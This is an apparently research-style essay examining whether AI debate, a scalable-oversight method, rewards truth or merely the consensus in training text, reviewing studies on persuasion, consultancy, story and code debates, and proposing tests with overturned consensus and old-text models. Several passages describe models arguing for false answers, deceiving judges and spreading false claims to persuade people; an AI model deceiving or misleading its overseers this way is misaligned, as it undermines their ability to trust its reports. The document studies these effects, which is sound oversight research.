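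Rand was commenting partly on *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. Telling a model to present many facts made it more persuasive, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60%, as Science News reports.

Hackenburg and colleagues' data could in principle show whether models argue better for one side of an issue. However, the results that Vargiu and Nai describe compare models, training methods and prompts, not opposite stances on the same issue. A model that becomes more persuasive overall might improve equally on both sides, so these results don't measure the difference in persuasiveness between sides.

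### What an opponent might change

None of these experiments included a second model to challenge any false claims the first one made. The listener could object, but people in the conspiracy experiments wrote only about 120 words each, while the models wrote about 800 to 2,600.

The closest thing to an opponent was the researchers' correction afterwards. In the first conspiracy experiment, people who had heard the case for a theory read a warning that the model might have used false information. They then talked to a second model, which was given the whole conversation and rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment.

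In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory also received a correction of any false claims in that case, and this time the original effect survived. So false claims could persuade people for a while, but the case for the accepted account held up better once someone checked it. The central claim behind AI debate predicts this result, which suggests that a truth advantage may appear only when there is an opponent.

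This was far from a fair debate, though, because the correcting model could see the first model's instructions and the first model couldn't reply. In a real debate, the dissenting model could defend its evidence or find new evidence, and might do better.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand also tried presenting the conversation to participants as a debate with the AI. The model's arguments against their theories worked about as well as before, reducing belief by 11.9 points. But the model debated only the participant, and it always defended the accepted account. The experiment could also have missed a difference of less than about 6 points.

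The choice of topic may have made the dissenting side unusually strong, because much has been written in support of popular conspiracy theories. On an obscure scientific question, a model might find very few dissenting arguments, and the same instruction to be accurate could weaken its case more.

The accepted accounts were also nearly always true, so an instruction to be accurate helped the side that was right. But a model has to rely on its own idea of what is accurate. If it had learned a mistaken consensus, the instruction could weaken the debater defending the truth, because the model might reject good evidence against the consensus as false or abandon the dissenting side altogether.

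## Could the imbalance explain debate results on COVID-19, climate and little-known technologies?

Two other experiments resemble AI debate more closely than the ones on conspiracy theories and elections. In each, two copies of the same model defended opposite answers to factual questions before human judges whose beliefs the researchers had already recorded. The judges were more accurate after the debates than before. This may be because true answers are easier to defend, but the judges would also have improved if the model were more skilled at arguing for accepted answers.

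### Debates on COVID-19 and climate change

In 2025, a team led from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested debate on disputed factual claims about COVID-19. A second version of the paper added human judges for claims about climate change. One copy of GPT-4o defended each claim and another attacked it, and the team gave both copies references to draw on. The team also ran consultancies for comparison.

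The judges were people in the United States with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. For COVID-19, those beliefs concerned where the virus came from, how effective vaccines are and how useful masks are. Each judge assessed several claims, both before and after hearing the arguments.

The labels for such claims have to come from published evidence and the scientists who assess it, so in practice the correct side was the consensus side.

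On COVID-19, debate helped and consultancy did not:

| Protocol | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate beat consultancy by about 10 points on COVID-19. The team reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two topics, so the benefit was apparently smaller on climate.

The debates raised judges' log-odds of answering correctly from 0.54 to 0.85, a shift of 0.31. A pure truth advantage and a pure strength gap would both produce this shift, but they would have opposite effects on claims where the consensus is wrong. Suppose judges were just as inclined to accept the consensus on those claims, so that only 36.8% of judges started out right. Debate would then raise their accuracy to about 44% if the shift came entirely from a truth advantage, but lower it to about 30% if the shift came entirely from a strength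 gap.

The pandemic did produce such claims. In early 2020, health authorities in many countries advised the public against wearing masks, then reversed that advice within months. If models trained on text that repeated the original advice had debated the question before the reversal, the results could have shown which prediction was right.

The strength gap would not need to be large to explain the debate results. When Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches to exploit judges' biases, verdicts shifted by about 0.35, slightly more than the effect of the COVID-19 debates.

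### Correct and incorrect consultants

The consultancies had almost no effect on average accuracy, but that average hides a large difference between correct and incorrect consultants. When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, these were the shares of judges who changed their minds:

| Judges | Correct consultant | Incorrect consultant |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.7% | 50.7% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 77.5% | 60.5% |
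| Sceptical beliefs | 72.1% | 39.1% |

Correct consultants were much more persuasive, but average accuracy barely changed because fewer judges started out wrong than right. About 61.4% had the right answer at first. If half of them met an incorrect consultant and 50.7% of those were persuaded, accuracy would have fallen by 15.6 points. If half of the other 38.6% met a correct consultant and 74.7% of those were persuaded, it would have risen by 14.4 points. Together, these changes give a final accuracy of about 60%, which is what the team found.

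Correct consultants scored 1.08 in log-odds and incorrect ones 0.03. The midpoint, about 0.55, measures how readily judges abandoned their first answer for any consultant. Each score is about 0.53 from the midpoint, and that distance measures the combined effect of everything that favoured the correct side.

Suppose the consensus is wrong on another set of claims and nothing else changes. If truth accounts for all of the 0.53, consultants defending the true answer still persuade 74.7% of the judges they oppose, and consultants defending the false one persuade 50.7%. If truth accounts for none of it, consultants defending the mistaken consensus persuade 74.7%, and those defending the true answer persuade 50.7%. If truth accounts for half, both groups persuade about 64%.

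The table can't show how much of the 0.53 comes from truth, because several other things favoured the correct consultants, including the references they were given. A true claim usually has better sources, and a consultant who has to work from sources can't easily make up for weak ones by inventing evidence. Supplying references may therefore have had a similar effect to Costello and colleagues' instruction to be accurate, which weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories. Any benefit from the references is part of the truth advantage if the sources are better because the claim is true, but part of the strength gap if the accepted view simply has more of them.

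GPT-4o may also have argued better for the accepted answer because it recalled more about that side or hedged less when defending it. Even so, consultants arguing for the incorrect answer persuaded about half of the judges who held the correct one to abandon it, so GPT-4o could argue persuasively against the answer labelled correct.

The judges also differed, because the correct consultants in the table faced people who had answered wrongly, while the incorrect ones faced people who had answered correctly. People who answered correctly may know more about the subject and be harder to persuade. The claims would differ as well, since people get some claims wrong far more often than others. Part of the gap between 74.7% and 50.7% could therefore come from differences in the judges or claims rather than in how well the consultants argued.

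However, a general lean towards the mainstream account doesn't explain the gap well. Such a lean should have made the gap wider among judges with mainstream beliefs, but the gap was 17 points for them and 33 points for the sceptics. Correct consultants persuaded nearly as many sceptics as mainstream judges. The sceptics differed mainly in resisting incorrect consultants, perhaps because they were more careful or distrusted the particular claims those consultants made.

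### Judges with opposite beliefs

The UCLA team argues that debate can guide biased judges towards the truth, and its results give this some support. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, and sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate. If judges had simply followed their existing beliefs, hearing an opponent's arguments should not have helped both groups.

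The two groups were also about equally accurate after the debates. The odds of a correct verdict were 1.10 times as high for mainstream judges as for sceptics (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 1.71). After consultancies, the ratio was 0.70 (0.42 to 1.10), so mainstream judges may have been less accurate than sceptics, though the interval includes 1. The team suggests that debate evens out the effect of prior beliefs, but its test of that idea was inconclusive (p = 0.13), so the difference between gains of 15.2 and 4.7 points could be due to chance.

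The judges' prior beliefs therefore can't explain the whole result. Recruiting judges with opposite beliefs addresses the judges' bias, but both groups still heard the same debaters. A more persuasive debater on the accepted side could therefore explain the result, because it would pull sceptics and mainstream judges in the same direction. The same would happen if the true answer were easier to argue for.

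The sceptics also call for caution because the judges' beliefs probably conflicted with the labels less than the group names suggest. A person can doubt that masks work and still judge most claims about the virus correctly, and sceptical judges were at least as accurate as mainstream ones after consultancies.

### What the consultants said

The team also had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash look for persuasion strategies in the transcripts, and counted a strategy only when both models found it. Correct consultants used conflicting evidence on 52% of claims with sceptical judges and 56% with mainstream judges, compared with 43% and 48% for incorrect consultants. Incorrect consultants appealed to critical thinking more often, on 20% and 23% of claims, compared with 15% for correct consultants with both groups of judges.

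We would expect this if GPT-4o had less material for the dissenting side, and it contrasts with the earlier debates on moral questions, where models cited more evidence when arguing against their own views. But there should be less good evidence for a false claim anyway, so an advantage from truth alone would produce the same result. The counts also show only whether a strategy was present, not whether the evidence was good.

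GPT-4o judged the same debates and was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people. It agreed with them on 67.9% of claims, whereas two judges with those accuracies would agree on only about 58% if their mistakes were unrelated. People and GPT-4o therefore tended to be wrong about the same claims. Perhaps the incorrect debater argued better in those debates, which would mean that the strength gap varied from claim to claim and sometimes favoured the dissenting side. Or those claims may have been hard for everyone.

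The team then gave GPT-4o judges personas that matched the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, including the sceptical ones. Accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% when the debaters knew which persona they were addressing. A judge's lean does not obviously explain this, since the personas had opposite beliefs. However, the judge and the debaters were all GPT-4o, so the judge may have shared the beliefs of the debater on the accepted side.

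### Debates on little-known technologies

Carro and colleagues built on the UCLA design but chose topics that most people would have no firm opinion on. They wrote 100 pairs of opposing claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each claim fit a broader view of its topic. For example, someone who believes that supersonic aircraft have never existed will more readily believe that American policy in the 1970s dealt with exploratory research than that it restricted an existing market.

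Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters wrote simultaneously, and the researchers made a second copy of every debate with the order of the arguments reversed. Neither debater had a document the judge couldn't see, so their advantage over the judge had to come from what the model already knew and how well it argued.

The researchers also required each debater to keep to a line of argument that fitted the broader view on its side. They feared that the debaters, which developers train to be truthful, might otherwise end up arguing the same position in different words. This risk applies mainly to the debater with the false answer, since a truthful model has little reason to abandon the true one. The requirement therefore addresses one form of strength gap, in which the dissenting debater gives up its side.

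Requiring each side to follow a broader view may have created another imbalance, though, by making lies unusually easy to refute. A debater that only has to argue that American policy in the 1970s concerned exploratory research has a fairly modest falsehood to defend. If it must also argue as though supersonic aircraft never existed, its opponent can win by describing Concorde. The true side had to follow its broader view as well, but that view was true. If the requirement did have this effect, the truth advantage would be larger than in a debate where each side could choose its own line of argument.

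### How much people improved

The five experiments involved 507 people. In the main debate experiment, people answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). A separate group met a single consultant, and its accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The 16-point rise looks larger than the UCLA team's, but part of it may be unrelated to which side argued better. The debate group began below 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing. If debate only made people doubt their first answers and guess again, their accuracy would rise to 50%, which would account for more than half of the improvement. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it could not improve this way.

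With 92 people, 57.6% is also not clearly better than guessing. The evidence is better when this group is combined with people who read a debate before discussing it with others. In the combined group, 61.3% of verdicts were correct, which is unlikely to be luck. Judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but only 27.6% of the verdicts were that confident.

An accuracy of 61.3% is 0.46 in log-odds. Carro and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about the topics, so the judges' leans should largely cancel out, leaving about 0.46 for truth and strength together. If truth accounts for all of it, judges would also be right about 61% of the time on topics where the accepted account is wrong, but if strength does, they would be right about 39% of the time. Every true answer was also the accepted one, as in the UCLA experiment,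 so the results fit both explanations.

Comparing topics might help show whether the training text causes a strength gap. If it does, debate should help most on topics where that text is most one-sided, whereas a pure truth advantage would not be expected to vary with the amount of text. But with 92 people spread over ten topics, there are only about nine per topic, far too few for this comparison.

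Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned from a debate carried over to a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The final figure was almost the same as when people were asked about the debated claim itself, and again it was not clearly better than chance. If the effect is real, people learned something about the topic beyond whether one claim was true. That would happen if the true side had explained the topic well, but a persuasive debater can also spread a mistaken general view this way.

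Combining several people's verdicts gave the largest gains. A simple vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, and a vote weighted by confidence raised it from 45.8% to 65.3%. But if the true side had the advantage because AI debaters argue better for the consensus view, voting would make errors more common wherever the consensus was wrong.

### Model judges that already knew the answers

The technologies were little known to the public, but not to the models. When Carro and colleagues gave AI judges no planted beliefs, most of them answered correctly before they had read a word of the debate:

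| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. If these judges could already answer the questions correctly without a debate, Claude Opus 4.5, which is more capable than any of them on standard tests, presumably could too. In most debates, then, one copy of Opus argued for the answer it would have given on its own, and the other argued against it. An AI judge's high score after such a debate may mostly reflect facts that the judge and the debaters had both learned.

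Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy could have fallen even if the true side was the more persuasive one. Suppose the false side talked Sonnet out of 10% of its correct answers, and the true side talked it out of 15% of its wrong ones. Sonnet started with far more correct answers than wrong ones, so it would lose 8.5 percentage points and gain only 2.2, a net loss that matches the drop the researchers observed.

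Gemma is a small model, and its accuracy fell to about chance. It may have judged the debates purely on persuasiveness and found the two sides equally good, in which case neither truth nor stronger arguments helped the accepted side much. But it might also have had trouble following the arguments. Each debate appeared in both orders, so a judge that always picked whichever side came first would score exactly 50%.

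Results were also mixed when Carro and colleagues gave the judges true or false general beliefs. When the judges started with a false belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Both judges read debates by the same model on the same claims, so the difference must come mainly from the judges. An advantage for one side may help a person or one model reach the right answer but have no effect on another model, or may be too weak to override the belief in that model's prompt.

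After reading a debate, the AI judges also discussed it among themselves, which gives a rough test of whether copies of one model argue better for the truth. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, either the majority or the minority was given a true belief. Minority judges with a true belief abandoned the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while minority judges with a false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

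If the debaters argued better for the accepted account, or if true positions had an advantage in debate, the results should have shown the opposite pattern. Carro and colleagues suggest that the incorrect positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges with false beliefs may have held them more firmly. The prompt told those judges what to believe, so they may have resisted good arguments because they were following instructions.

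The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models and personas. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges abandoned the correct answer 11.1% of the time and adopted it 27.8% of the time. The uniform panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, so the apparent strength of false positions there may be specific to that model. Even without a planted belief, Sonnet was one of the judges that did worse after reading a debate.

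## Does the true side still win when the training text does not contain the answer?

In the debates about COVID-19 and little-known technologies, the true answer was also the accepted one, so the model may have argued better for it because the training text contained more support for it. Questions that nobody has written about avoid this problem. If the true side still wins on those, its advantage must come from something other than support in the training text.

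The true side's advantage could have causes other than the truth of its answer, though. The judge may lean towards one answer, or a model may argue less well when it detects that its assigned answer is false.

Researchers have run debates whose answers were not in the training text, using short stories, logic puzzles and programming problems, though they did so to study other questions. The true side usually won, most clearly when the judge could check the evidence. Checking is much harder on a contested question about medicine or history.

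### Stories the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues took their questions from old science-fiction stories in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, and most readers given only 45 seconds with the story answered incorrectly.

This setup almost eliminates the judge's lean, because no one can use general knowledge to work out what happened in an invented world. In 91% of debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The debaters in the main experiment were people, mostly from New York University's debate team, so the judges' 84% accuracy can't have come from a language model's training text.

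Debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted as genuine, but the judge saw only 3.5% of the story on average. The true side could have done even better, since the honest debater had missed important evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. Human consultants who defended wrong answers without an opponent deceived the judge 40% of the time.

GPT-4 was much worse at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize, but judges could never be quite sure that an honest consultant was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness and honesty may partly explain GPT-4's poor performance on the wrong side. So a model may argue badly for the false side even when there is no majority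 view to follow, perhaps because it has access to the story and can identify the false answer.

### Models that debate the same stories

All the debaters in Khan and colleagues' study were models. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the arguments, in three rounds of up to 150 words. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo picked the right answer 48% of the time with neither the story nor a debate, 76% after a debate, and 92.5% with the whole story. Human judges were right 60% of the time without a debate and 88% with one.

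Michael and colleagues point out that GPT-4's training text probably includes these stories. If the model had memorized the answers, it should have scored higher than 48%, which is no better than guessing. With only 47 questions, the test can't rule out a little recall, but the debaters were the same model, so they can hardly have relied on memorized answers.

By the Elo formula, 76% accuracy in debates between two copies of one model means that the model is rated about 200 points higher when it defends the right answer than when it defends the wrong one. At 88% accuracy, the gap is about 350 points. By comparison, Liu and colleagues' rewritten speeches had an effect of about 60 points.

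Some of that gap may arise because debaters tend to avoid lying. Khan and colleagues found that debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, which inflates the judge's accuracy. They reworked their prompts to prevent this, but could not stop the concessions on general-knowledge and mathematics questions. They also recommend using long stories because these offer quotations for both sides.

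But reluctance doesn't explain why the gap grew as debaters became more persuasive. The researchers made models more persuasive partly by having them write up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This should discard half-hearted arguments, and so help the wrong side more. It did in consultancies, but in debates it helped the right side more, which suggests that a skilled opponent can expose a false argument however well it is presented. This is some of the best evidence that the true side has a real advantage.

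### How much the quotations contributed

The researchers then varied whether the debaters could argue, quote, or do both. AI judges were least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could do both, and most accurate when they could only quote. Free argument therefore helped the wrong side on balance. Most of the human judges who answered a survey also said they relied mainly on quotations.

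AI judges took little account of whether a quotation was marked as verified until they were given stricter instructions. With an early prompt, their accuracy hardly changed when the researchers relabelled one side's genuine quotations as unverified. With the stricter instructions, accuracy rose when the researchers relabelled the wrong side's quotations and fell when they relabelled the right side's.

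Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater could make up a different story in which its answer is correct. They also warn that stronger models may know things from training that are hard to cite and verify.

When a question is about what a story says, genuine quotations from the story can settle it. But a genuine quotation from a medical paper shows only what that paper says. Both debaters may quote real papers, and the judge still has to decide which to believe. If one side has fifty papers to choose from and the other has two, verified quotations could favour the majority. Debate raised people's accuracy on the stories by about 1.6 in log-odds, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a rise of only about 0.3 on contested COVID-19 claims.

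### When the judge sees the same material

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from Google DeepMind, tested whether debate still helps when the debaters have no extra information to reveal to the judge. The researchers drew 128 questions from each of nine datasets. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models.

On three datasets, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. Debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On five others, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge, science and popular misconceptions, the judge and debaters saw the same material. The researchers compared judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy when they simply answered the question:

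| Judge | Effect of debate with shared material |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

Much of the benefit in the story debates may therefore have come from telling the judge things it didn't know. Khan and colleagues found something similar when GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten standard tests without hidden material. Debate beat the other methods only on TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. That is mildly encouraging, since some of the training text presumably repeats those misconceptions, but the right answers on TruthfulQA are also the ones experts accept.

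All the debaters in the DeepMind study were rated higher when they defended the right answer, most clearly on the datasets with shared material. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, could often answer these questions itself, and the ratings combined logic puzzles with exam questions whose answers are in textbooks. The judge's own knowledge or the training text could therefore have produced much of the difference, so the result may not show that the true side has an advantage without hidden evidence.

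The training text is less likely to contain the answers to PrOntoQA, one of the logic datasets, because its problems are about made-up facts, such as whether a cat called Fae is herbivorous. The researchers read 12 PrOntoQA debates that their strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. So the true side can lose even when it has the better argument, because the judge can't follow it.

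They also read 12 failures on TruthfulQA. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it to suit its answer. In another, the judge could not have settled the dispute without looking something up. Both problems seem likely to be more common in contested questions than in logic puzzles.

### When a model defends its own answer

The DeepMind researchers also examined open debates, in which one model defends the answer it believes and its opponent must take the other side. They reused existing debates and identified the debater whose assigned answer matched the one Gemini gave when asked directly. Gemini's answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of those with shared material and 71% of those with images.

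When Gemini's answer was wrong, the opponent was defending the truth against the model's own beliefs, much as a dissenting debater would if the consensus were mistaken. Judges were right less often in these debates than in those where Gemini's answer was correct. This may be because a model argues worse against its own beliefs, but it could also be because the judge shared them. The questions Gemini gets wrong are also probably harder.

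The opponent still made a large difference. In open consultancy, where Gemini defended its own answer alone, judges believed it about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent, they caught many more of its mistakes, but also rejected some correct answers they would otherwise have accepted. So an opponent arguing against its own prior can be useful even if it is the weaker debater.

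### Code and logic puzzles

Elasky and colleagues used questions whose answers don't depend on expert opinion. These were 976 programming problems, where a solution is correct if it passes hidden tests, and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, where a model has to work out the rule behind some example grids and produce a new grid that exactly matches the hidden answer. The programming problems come from public contests, so the training text may include published solutions to some of them, but the judge had to assess a newly written solution.

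One copy of a model, the proposer, wrote the solution. Another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with it. Both then argued for their positions, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone.

The researchers scored the judges using F1, which is defined as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For correct solutions, P is the share of the judge's approvals that went to correct solutions, and R is the share of correct solutions that the judge approved. The overall score is the average of the score for correct solutions and the same score for incorrect ones.

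| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) | Judge checked the solution: consultancy | Judge checked the solution: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 31% |
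| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, so the gains for the three successful pairs range from about 7 to 16 points.

In the successful pairs, the critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, while in the other two pairs the critic was no better. The judges in the successful pairs also checked the critic's claims, for example by tracing a program on the input the critic said would break it. In the other pairs, the judges checked less once a critic was present and tended to summarise what it had said.

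Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and failed in the other two, so the results can't show whether either condition would be enough alone. A further test supports the claim about relative skill. When the researchers replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model used for the debaters, debate worked as well as before, but the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the stronger judge needed less help.

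Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions. Opus 4.5, however, had been rejecting too many correct solutions, and the critic mainly persuaded it to accept them. Since the critic corrected opposite errors in different judges, it evidently did more than make judges more likely to reject solutions.

Judges did as well after reading only the critic's opening statement as after a full debate, and in the successful pairs they gave the same verdict both ways 94% to 99% of the time. The DeepMind study also found no benefit from three rounds over one. The true side's advantage in these experiments therefore seems to come from a good second opinion that the judge can check. The experiments give little support to the original hope for debate, which was that repeated questioning would expose lies.

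Even a computer-checked answer key can be wrong. In earlier debates on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, judges approved up to 90% of the solutions that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw the solution alone. Elasky and colleagues traced the increase to faulty tasks. One task was to list the dates in a range, including both end points. For 1 to 10 January the correct answer is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters gave ten and the judge approved, but this correct verdict was scored as an error. An automated review found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. The debates helped the researchers find the faulty labels.

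### If the critic only recalls the consensus

These experiments are partial evidence against the claim that debate's accuracy comes from majority views in the training text. Both people and models can argue more successfully for the true side than for the false side even when there is no majority view to draw on. But in the clearest cases, the judge could rely on a genuine quotation or check a claim about a program or a grid.

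On a contested empirical question, a critic may know the right answer only because it remembers what experts think. We can infer what would happen then from the conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified, although they did not test such questions. Suppose a critic picks the consensus answer 90% of the time, and a less knowledgeable judge picks it 65% of the time:

| | Accuracy where the consensus is right | Accuracy where the consensus is wrong |
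|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 65% | 35% |
| Critic | 90% | 10% |

The critic scores 25 points higher than the judge where the consensus is right and 25 points lower where it is wrong. Elasky and colleagues recommend checking that the critic is better than the judge before using debate. This critic would pass that check if the test questions were labelled by consensus. In Elasky and colleagues' successful critic-judge pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. If a judge followed this critic as closely, the judge's score would fall from 35% to about 10% on the questions where the consensus is wrong.

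Checking the critic's claims might not prevent this. A judge can test a program on an example, but it may only be able to check a medical claim against its own memory of the same consensus. The reversal would be smaller if the critic could analyse raw data, find an error in a calculation or point to a contradiction that the judge could see. The critic would then rely less on recall and might be right where the experts were wrong.

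Letting the critic choose its side adds another risk. In the code and puzzle debates, critics made most of their mistakes by approving wrong solutions. If the proposer and critic have both learned the same mistaken consensus, the critic will probably agree with the proposer, and the judge won't hear the case against it. Assigning one model to dissent would avoid this, but that model would have to argue against its own prior, possibly with little evidence to cite.

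## How can debater strength be told apart from truth, and can the imbalance be reduced?

To tell truth from debating strength, researchers need cases in which AI debaters argue better for the wrong answer. They can look for questions on which the consensus turned out to be wrong, or change the text the debaters are trained on.

### When later evidence overturns the consensus

Doctors often adopt a practice before a large trial has tested it. Some trials confirm the practice and others reverse it. A model whose training ended before the trials would have learned all these practices as accepted medicine, so its copies could debate them without knowing which ones the trials would confirm.

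In the log-odds model, a correct verdict has log-odds of t + (s + c) on confirmed practices and t − (s + c) on reversed ones. Half the sum of the two is t, and half the difference is s + c. If judges were right 70% of the time on confirmed practices and 50% on reversed ones, t and s + c would both be about 0.42. The number of questions of each kind needed to detect that difference is

n = [1.96 √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.7 − 0.5)² ≈ 93

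Here 0.6 is the average of the two accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Telling 70% from 60% would take about 356 questions of each kind. The questions also have to be independent. Ten debates on each of ten questions don't count as 100 independent questions, because anything peculiar to a question affects all ten of its debates. With 93 questions of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for s + c would run from about 0.12 to 0.72, so the test could detect an imbalance but not measure it precisely.

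The design assumes that t is the same for both kinds of question. If doctors adopted the reversed practices because the early evidence happened to favour them, t would be smaller for those practices, and accuracy would drop even without a strength gap. To check for this, researchers could give both debaters the results of the later trial in half of the debates. If the dissenting side still did badly with those results, missing evidence could not fully explain the drop in accuracy.

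Suitable questions are also scarce. Current models were trained on text explaining that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, so old reversals of consensus like that one are no use. More reversals have happened since the training cutoffs of older models, but those models argue less well.

Two recent cases come from mathematics. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Arranging the points in a grid gives a number of pairs that grows only slightly faster than n, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. The company said the prevailing belief had been that the grid was close to optimal. According to a Chinese news report, *OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said that most mathematicians had assumed the conjecture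 was true and had tried to prove it. Still, mathematicians knew the question was open, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) points out that Erdős offered a cash prize for either a proof or a disproof.

The Jacobian conjecture held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere for a polynomial map, another polynomial map must undo it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had refuted this in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify. It is less clear whether most specialists had expected the conjecture to be true. The problem was notorious for proofs that turned out to contain mistakes, but this shows only that many people had tried to prove it.

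Neither conjecture would make a good debate question. A debater that had the Jacobian counterexample could show it to the judge, and one without it would have very little to say. The outcome would depend on whether the model could find the counterexample, not on how well it argued. For the unit distance disproof, even an abridged version of the model's reasoning ran to more than 75,000 words. Few judges could check that, so they would have to rely on the debaters' descriptions. Medical reversals are more like the disputes that debate would have to settle, since both sides usually have some evidence.

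### Judges with opposite beliefs

Overturned questions separate t from s + c, but not s from c. To separate those two, people with opposite beliefs can judge the same transcripts. Both groups see the same arguments, so any difference between their verdicts comes from the judges.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and Carro and colleagues both did this, but only where the accepted answer was correct, which left t and s combined. Researchers could separate all three by using both kinds of judge on both kinds of question. With invented values of 0.5 for t, 0.3 for s and 0.8 for c, the judges' accuracy would be:

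| | Judges who lean towards the consensus | Judges who lean against it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus right | 83% | 50% |
| Consensus wrong | 35% | 73% |

In log-odds, t is the average of these four figures, and s is half the difference between the top row's average and the bottom row's. The term c is half the difference between the average for judges whose lean favours the right answer (83% and 73%) and the average for judges whose lean favours the wrong one (50% and 35%).

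This calculation assumes that the judge's lean is fixed, which may not be true. The beliefs that Carro and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 produced a lean of about 2.5 after debates. After consultancies, the model was 75% accurate when given the true belief and 21% accurate when given the false one, which implies a lean of 1.2. A debate always includes some arguments for what the judge already believes, whereas a consultant may argue only for the other side. An estimate of c from one protocol may therefore not hold for another.

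### Models trained only on old text

A model that had never seen the modern consensus could debate questions that experts settled long ago. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a current model to behave as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove what it learned later.

Several groups have instead trained models on old text alone. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931, and a twin with the same design trained on modern web text. Most geologists in 1930 rejected the idea that continents move, which modern geologists accept. Suppose two copies of talkie debate the question, then two copies of its twin, with the same judge. The strength gap should favour fixed continents in the first debate and moving continents in the second, while the truth and the judge's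 lean stay the same. Half the difference between the judge's log-odds in the two debates would be the average strength gap. It doesn't matter if talkie is the weaker model overall, because that affects both of its copies.

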